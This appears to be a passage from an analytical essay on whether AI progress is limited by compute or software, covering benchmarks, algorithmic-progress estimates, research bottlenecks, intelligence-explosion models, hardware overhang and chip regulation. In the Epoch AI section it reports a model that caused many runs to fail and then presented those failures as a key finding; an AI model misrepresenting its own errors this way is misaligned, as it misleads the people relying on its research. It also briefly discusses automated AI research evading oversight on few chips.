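The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work, including freelance projects in architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. By the following summer Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable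 5.2.

Projects that take people longer are no harder for AI on this index. Models finish some digital art that would take a person hours in minutes, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled musician does quickly. We can therefore infer little about other work from a time horizon measured on software.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models met 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to employees, too few for any of the work to be usable without revision. For example, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low in a pilot experiment that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong,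 2026) found that none of six models, including two newer leading models, met the employee standard on any task.

The result is so stark partly because Epoch AI removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step.

### Reading the successes and the failures

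Fable 5.2 matched or beat the professional on about two in five freelance projects. If it ran at less than 10^15 FLOP/s, as its price suggests, then Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 is enough for those projects and may be far more than they need. Success on particular tasks doesn't show how much computing the whole brain requires. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies better than any person with a tiny fraction of the computing. Language models are better evidence than calculators because one system handles law, programming and drawing without a separate design for each.

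The other three-fifths of the projects are harder to interpret. A model may fail because it needs more FLOP/s, because its developers trained it on the wrong things, or because it can't operate the necessary software. One way to separate these causes is to give the same model more computation and see whether it succeeds. The Center for AI Safety did something close to this by adding a second agent that criticises the first one's work and sends it back for revision. This improved the results. The two agents take turns, however, so the improvement came from more total computation and a fresh check, while the rate of computation stayed about the same.

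Gundlach and colleagues instead looked at past progress, comparing how fast record scores rose with how fast scores rose at a fixed cost. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, holding the cost fixed roughly halved the rate of improvement. On AIME, a mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, record scores rose only 14% and 12% faster than scores at a fixed cost.

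So in software and competition mathematics, models came to solve many problems they had previously failed, while spending on running them rose little. A fixed budget buys somewhat more computing each year, and the record scores come from only five to seven models per test. Even so, the pattern suggests that a model's failure at a task today is weak evidence that the task needs more than 10^15 FLOP/s. The pattern is equally weak evidence that less is enough, since some of the remaining tasks may differ in kind from those that models have already learned.

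### What language models leave out

A brain also controls a body, interprets sights and sounds, and keeps learning. A model that writes reports does only part of that work, so comparing its 10^13 FLOP/s with a whole brain's 10^15 seems unfair.

The size of the unfairness depends on what share of the brain the task uses:

| Share of the brain that does the model's kind of work | Whole-brain figure implied by a model running at 10^13 FLOP/s |
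|---|---|
| 10% | 10^14 |
| 1% | 10^15 |
| 0.1% | 10^16 |

Nobody knows which row is right. If the last row is right, the model uses ten times as much computing as the part of the brain it replaces, and a machine that did everything with the same efficiency would need more than 10^15.

The reply is that employers pay for particular tasks. An accountant's brain also controls balance, but a program doesn't need that ability to prepare accounts equally well. For work done at a computer, the parts of the brain that the work doesn't use are irrelevant, and the right number is the compute needed to run a successful system. The range of that work is also widening. In the Remote Labor Index tests, agents look at screenshots, click and type, and use 3D design and video editing programs.

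That answer is much weaker for learning on the job. A model can use whatever is in the text before it, but its weights normally stay fixed while people use it. The arithmetic needed to change them is manageable. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic as running a model, so a 10^11-parameter model that trained on everything it processed would need 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The number of chips would rise much more than the arithmetic, because each copy would need its own weights. The enormous amounts of data that current models need also suggest that such training would not let a model learn a job as quickly as a person does.

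The tests fit this concern. METR compares AI agents with people who have little background on the task, such as a new hire or a contractor, and the agents do well. Epoch AI compares them with employees who know the organisation's style and standards, and the agents fall short. In Epoch AI's tests, models also did worse at picking up patterns from examples and at tasks that called for judgement. So the evidence that 10^15 is enough is good for self-contained computer work, but thin for physical work and for jobs that take people months to learn.

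### The falling price of the same performance

The computing needed for a given level of performance is also falling. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast the cost of reaching the same test score fell, using token prices collected from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used on the test, because a reasoning model can have a lower price per token and still cost more per answer.

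The cost of models that offered the best performance at their price fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. Gundlach and colleagues separated the causes by looking at open-weight models, which sell at a small markup because many companies can host them. The cost fell faster among all models than among open-weight ones, and they attributed the difference to competition. They then divided the open-weight trend by the fall in hardware prices and attributed the rest to better algorithms.

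| Yearly factor | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall in cost | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| More competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |

The effects of the three causes multiply to give the total fall. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for about a fifth of the fall on GPQA-Diamond and a seventh on AIME. "Algorithms" here includes better training data, mixture-of-experts designs and training small models to imitate large ones.

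The size of the effect is uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for the total on GPQA-Diamond runs from 2.4 to 11.5, and the interval for SWE-bench Verified includes the possibility of no fall. The threefold figure describes the best available models. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model instead of only the best value at each price, the cost on GPQA-Diamond fell by a factor of just 1.2 a year, less than cheaper hardware alone would give.

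If it holds, a task that takes a machine 10^15 FLOP/s today will take about 10^14 FLOP/s in two years. So the compute an existing system uses to run is only a temporary upper limit on what the task requires.

Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because record-holding models became larger and reasoned for longer. At $26.54 for 45 minutes, Fable 5.2 costs about $35 an hour, slightly more than the $30 hourly wage used earlier.

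## Does enough hardware mean that software is the bottleneck?

The claim that only software is missing rests on a short argument:

1. Some program running on 10^15 FLOP/s would match a person at every mental task.
2. Hardware that delivers 10^15 FLOP/s is affordable.
3. No existing system matches people at everything.
4. Therefore, what is missing is the software.

Each premise is plausible. Carlsmith thinks the first is more likely than not, a small company could pay the roughly $86,000 behind the second, and current models still fail at many freelance and office jobs. The conclusion follows in a narrow sense, because someone who already owned suitable hardware would need only the program. But the argument doesn't support the broader claim people usually take from it, that more chips would not help much and that progress now depends on ideas.

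### Missing things and bottlenecks

Software includes trained weights, and Carlsmith describes training as turning computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to make. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played about 5 million games against itself to produce its weights. A shortage of software can therefore result from a shortage of hardware for training. A few H100s can run GPT-3, but one H100 would have needed about 25 years to train it.

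The first premise is also only that a suitable program exists, and finding one could take a great deal of computation. Suppose a lock has a ten-digit code. Anyone who knows the code can open the lock in seconds, so only the code is missing. Finding it by trying one code a second could take up to 317 years, but a thousand machines working at that rate on copies of the lock would need less than four months.

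A bottleneck is the input that would speed progress most if there were more of it. When a machine is trying to open a lock by guessing its code, the code is missing, but the bottleneck is the number of guesses per second. If the code were written in a notebook in the next room, searching the room would help far more than adding machines. Finding a human-level program could resemble either case, or it could require both computation and insight, in proportions that nobody knows yet.

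### What sets the pace

Moravec thought that computing power determined how fast AI advanced and that software would follow, so he considered a gap between the two normal and temporary. Carlsmith, more cautiously, says his figures do not imply that AI as capable as the brain will arrive soon, because he did not study how hard such AI would be to create.

Byrnes thinks hardware stopped being the obstacle some time ago, since one gaming PC is probably enough. He was quite confident that building a system as capable as von Neumann would take important new ideas. He thinks AI still lacks a learning method like the brain's, which a small team might work out by trial and error. He was less sure that a lower standard of human-level AI required new ideas, because a much larger language model might reach it without them. The abilities of language models in 2026 make that look more plausible than it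 did when he wrote.

Cannell also sees a software gap, even though hardware is now close to the brain's. He expects hardware to reach parity with the brain first and software somewhat later, and he thinks the gap is already closing. He disagrees with Byrnes mainly about what the software will look like, because he thinks today's neural networks already learn much the same things as brains when they have similar training data.

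Other researchers attribute more of AI's progress to computing. Between 2012 and 2023, the computation used in leading language-model training runs grew by about seven orders of magnitude, while better algorithms contributed about four. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, the research group Forethought assumes an even split for more recent years. If better algorithms depend on large amounts of computing, even that split overstates software's contribution.

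### Do better methods depend on scale?

By one widely used estimate, better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested old methods against new ones to find out where those gains came from.

They trained small language models with and without particular improvements and measured how much computation each needed to reach the same accuracy. Most individual changes saved less than half the computation. Together, the tested changes made a small model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, a kind of network common in language research before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for changes they did not test brought the total to about 76, far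 below 22,000.

They attribute most of the difference to the Transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, whose advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. In their tests, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. If the trend extends to the training budgets of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, the Transformer needs 352 times less. They estimate a further factor of 3.7 from the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 correction to how developers divide computation between a larger model and more data, and 2.6 from changes whose benefit doesn't depend on scale. Multiplied together, these factors give about 3,400, and on a logarithmic scale 88% of that comes from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule.

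A developer with a small computing budget gained much less from the same inventions. At 10^16 FLOP, algorithms improved perhaps twentyfold over the decade, while Moore's law would improve hardware 32-fold. The methods that matter most at large scale may look unimpressive in a small trial, so a shortage of computing power could keep researchers from discovering good methods as well as from using them.

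A steady trend in "algorithmic progress" can come partly from growth in computing. If developers stopped inventing anything and only trained larger Transformers each year, the models' efficiency would keep rising relative to an LSTM, by about 63% a year in one of Gundlach and colleagues' examples. It would not rise at all relative to an ordinary Transformer of the same size.

The main weakness is the extrapolation from small models, the largest of which had 29 million parameters, about a six-thousandth as many as GPT-3. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, and tuning them better might reduce the Transformer's advantage. The experiments also stop at methods from 2023, before reasoning models became common. Still, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) came to a similar conclusion by examining inventions one by one. Some help at any scale, but the most important tend to depend on large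 amounts of computing.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses two simple formulas to show how limited compute could prevent better algorithms from raising capability. Capability is usually assumed to equal *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100, and raising *A* to 1,000 raises capability to 10,000. In an extreme case of scale dependence, capability is instead the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*. Raising *A* to 1,000 then leaves capability at 100, because there is too little compute to use the better algorithms.

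They also offer another explanation for the same history. Perhaps researchers found methods that suit large training runs because they were planning large training runs. If computing stopped growing, they might look for methods that get more from a fixed amount and find many. We can't tell from past data which explanation is right, because the computing available to leading developers never stopped growing. A direct test would be to give strong research teams a fixed amount of computing for several years and see whether their progress slowed.

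Some of what counts as algorithmic progress comes from better data, though researchers disagree about how much. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better datasets gave no more than a threefold gain but call that estimate highly uncertain, while Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that data accounts for most algorithmic progress. Filtering web text more carefully may give only a one-time improvement. Developers can produce new training problems more easily in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, than in biology, where checking may require a slow and expensive experiment. In some fields, the main bottleneck may therefore be experience, which faster chips and better programs don't supply by themselves.

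### Exchanging researchers for chips

Much of the dispute about bottlenecks is over whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, which is how much the mix of two inputs changes when their relative price changes.

Suppose the price of computing halves relative to researchers' wages. A company that minimises its costs will then use four times (2^2) as much computing per researcher if σ is 2, but only about 1.4 times (2^0.5) as much if σ is 0.5. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. If σ is 0, the company uses them in fixed proportions, such as one driver per taxi.

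A standard formula shows what σ means for research on a fixed supply of chips. If *K* is the computing available for experiments and *L* is the amount of research labour, the pace of progress is

[½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

The halves give labour and computing equal weight. Setting both inputs to 1 gives the present pace. The table shows what happens when labour increases but computing does not.

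| σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | none |

The rows differ by less than a factor of three when labour increases tenfold, but by a factor of more than a hundred when it increases a thousandfold. Evidence from ordinary changes in staffing is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if AI suddenly supplied a thousand times as much research labour.

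The formula is symmetrical, so at σ = 0.71 a lab with unlimited chips and its present staff could also go only six times faster. The bottleneck is whichever input the lab has too little of, and buying more of that input can make the other one the bottleneck.

### Estimates from AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu examined whether an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration in which AI improves AI, could happen without more hardware. They tried to estimate σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, comparing how much research computing each company used per employee with wages and the price of renting chips.

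Two analyses of the same data gave opposite answers. Measuring computing in FLOP gave a σ of 2.58, which implies that computing and labour are easy to substitute for each other. Measuring it by the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest training runs gave a σ of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make the two inputs almost perfect complements.

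The disagreement comes from whether the price of computing is measured per FLOP or per full-scale experiment. Companies' spending on computing rose relative to their spending on researchers. A FLOP became much cheaper relative to a researcher's time, so by the first measure companies spent more on the input that was getting cheaper, as they would if computing could replace labour. But training runs grew so quickly that a full-scale experiment became more expensive relative to wages. By that measure, companies spent more on computing even as its price rose, as they would if they needed a certain number of large experiments per researcher.

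The data are too weak to decide between the two. There are only 27 observations, one per company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. An Epoch AI estimate for the same company and year, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, has OpenAI using nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs, though the two sources may define research differently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive.

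Because good estimates for AI research are lacking, some researchers have borrowed estimates from other industries. Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, and argued that a similar figure for AI research would stop a software-driven acceleration early. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that such estimates come from periods when the ratio of labour to capital changed by perhaps a factor of two. They also measure the effect of adding more workers, whereas AI could supply researchers who think faster or better than today's. Researchers can also design a smaller experiment that answers the same question, an option with no equivalent in a factory.

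Forethought also questions whether full-scale experiments are essential. Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so researchers could run far fewer near-full-scale experiments. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it apparently did not. This is a good objection to the estimate near zero, but Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken it, because measured progress can remain steady while researchers make fewer discoveries, as long as training runs keep growing.

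Forethought puts σ for AI research between about 0.83 and 1, a range in which computing power would limit progress only after a large acceleration. It gives a 10% to 40% chance that software improvements alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 within a year. Those figures are based mostly on judgement about what an unlimited supply of excellent researchers could accomplish.

Doubling both labour and chips might not double research progress either. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two research teams with twice the resources of one may make the same discovery twice, and the second discovery adds almost nothing.

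### AI researchers also run on chips

Research labour and computing are becoming harder to distinguish because AI now does some of the labour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August. By October the figure was $2,400.

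At the late-November rental price, $2,400 pays for about 34 H100s for a full day, or around 14 brain-equivalents at 40% utilisation. The real number of chips is probably lower, because list prices include a profit margin. But if this is how companies will find the missing software, they will need hardware to run the AI researchers, to run their experiments and to train the final model.

A second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), measures what the agents could do on their own. In October they completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results were very uneven across types of task, with agents succeeding at 79% of those that involved monitoring training runs but failing at 75% of the complex programming tasks for serving models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run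 checks*). Some researchers' agents cost as much as $23,000 a day.

As agents take over the easier work, the remaining work limits progress more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by treating research tasks as complements, so that improving AI at tasks it already does well matters less than extending it to new ones. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other obstacles shrink. Its researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but its computing power had also grown a lot, so the record doesn't show how much of the increase came from the agents.

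AI might also reduce the computing power that research needs by choosing better experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of how well Claude and human researchers make decisions in AI research. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

Better judgement can replace some chips. A lab that got twice as much from each experiment would be roughly as well off as one with twice as many chips for experiments. But winning such comparisons doesn't show how much computing power a lab would save, or that small experiments predict what will work in the largest training runs. If they don't, a lab could choose its experiments perfectly and still have to wait for enough computing power to run the big ones.

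### Could software keep improving on fixed hardware?

Cunningham and colleagues give a condition under which AI research would keep accelerating without more training compute or human researchers. They multiply three elasticities, each of which measures the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

return to research × research gain from better AI × AI gain from better algorithms > 1.

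They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They use 6.5 for the AI gain from better algorithms, based on Epoch AI's index of model capability, which combines scores from many tests. The remaining elasticity must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means a model one point higher on the index must make AI research about 15% more productive.

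Anthropic's staff estimated in early 2026 that AI had made them about four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since February 2025, so the productivity gain per point was at most ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09, or 9%, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high but that the gain per point is increasing, so the condition could hold soon.

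The figure of 6.5 is less certain than it looks, because it is based on the effect of training compute on capability and on the assumption that better algorithms have the same effect as an equal increase in compute. If the benefit of new algorithms depends on scale, that assumption is wrong, and algorithmic improvements on fixed hardware would probably raise capability less than the calculation implies.

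Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, are more open to a rapid acceleration. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They use a measure, *r*, of whether growth in automated research labour would outpace the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, and one study they cite estimates it at 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress down, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

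A shortage of computing power might well prevent software alone from causing an intelligence explosion, but the evidence is mixed. The limited data suggest that it would if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, but nobody knows how many more they will be able to predict this way. Companies could help settle the question by publishing how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

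### What spending and rents show

A company's spending roughly indicates which input would help most. If the company minimises its costs, a 1% increase in an input raises its research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If computing makes up most of the rest, 10% more computing adds about 6% to research effort, and 10% more researchers add about 3%.

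At current prices, the last dollar an AI company spends on hardware should help as much as the last dollar it spends on researchers, since otherwise it would move money from one to the other. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that hardware is plentiful and only ideas are scarce, or with the idea that researchers hardly matter. AI companies have been adding both. Their staff grew by a factor of two to three a year from 2023 to 2025, and the world's AI computing capacity has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, by one estimate.

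Rising rents for chips that are several years old also show that computing power is scarce relative to demand. Customers would not pay more for an H100 in late 2026 than in late 2025 unless they had profitable uses for it with existing software. But many of them use the chips to serve their own users, which may do little to advance research. Better software can also cause the shortage, because a model that does more useful work makes every chip that can run it more valuable. Rents therefore can't show whether more chips or new ideas would bring transformative AI sooner.

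### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is a stock of existing chips that could immediately run a much better program if someone found one. If matching the brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s and chips run at 40% utilisation, the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 16 million brain-equivalents. If a company then found a human-level program that efficient, the hardware for millions of copies would already exist. If each copy needed 10^17 FLOP/s instead, the same chips could run only about 160,000.

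Some people conclude that discovering the program early would be safer, while there are fewer chips to run it. A program discovered later could spread faster and give governments less time to respond. By the same reasoning, a pause in AI research could be dangerous if chip production continued. If the stock of chips grew 2.6 times a year, it would grow from 16 million brain-equivalents to about 108 million during a two-year pause.

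Byrnes thinks this argument comes too late. If a gaming card can run a human-level system, people already own so many that a few years' difference wouldn't matter. Nvidia had reportedly sold 130,000 of the relevant model by early 2023, when he was writing.

The overhang is smaller if good algorithms depend on large training runs, because a company would then approach the human-level program through a series of increasingly expensive models, giving others some warning. It is also smaller if most existing chips are busy with profitable work, because the owner of a new program would have to outbid their current users. The change would be most abrupt if the program needed little compute both to train and to run, and Byrnes notes how uncertain the training requirement is. Estimating from the brain gives a ratio of training compute to running compute about ten million times lower than extrapolating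 from language models does.

### Limits on chips and on training runs

A government that wants to slow the development of powerful AI could restrict the supply of chips or cap the size of training runs. Which of these would work depends on whether software is the bottleneck.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, developers with limited chips can't train larger models, gain less from existing algorithms, and may fail to notice better ones. If computing and labour are complements in research, limiting chips would slow progress further, because even a huge number of automated researchers would soon lack the computing to run their experiments. Restrictions would also favour the largest companies if those companies kept most of the chips, because new algorithms help most at large scale.

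If Byrnes is right, chip limits would mostly fail to prevent the danger. He thinks a new learning method might come from a startup or a university group, since people do far more experiments on small clusters than on large ones. A rule that applied only to training runs above 10^26 FLOP, for example, would not cover a system that learned as efficiently as a person and needed 10^24. Someone could then run that system at home. Byrnes also rejects the argument that we would be safe because large companies would always have more powerful AI than a careless individual, because a system's ability to make a pandemic virus doesn't depend on how capable other systems are.

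Between those cases, a cap on individual training runs is easier to get around than a limit on total computing. If labour and computing are good substitutes, a company under a cap could use its spare chips to run automated researchers that look for methods needing less training. OpenAI provided a small example in August 2026, when it restricted its Astra models to more secure computing environments. In the following week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59%, but the chips assigned to other models rose by 17%. This made up for about 85% of the reduction, so the company's total use of chips was almost unchanged.

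Chan and colleagues suggest measures aimed more directly at automated research. Governments could require companies to report how much of it they do, make further increases depend on safety measures, and prepare with data-centre operators to pause particular workloads. They warn that a government could abuse these powers by slowing every company except a favoured one. The measures would work best while automated research needs large data centres, as it does now. They would work much less well once an efficient human-level program was available, because a few chips might then be enough to continue the research undetected.
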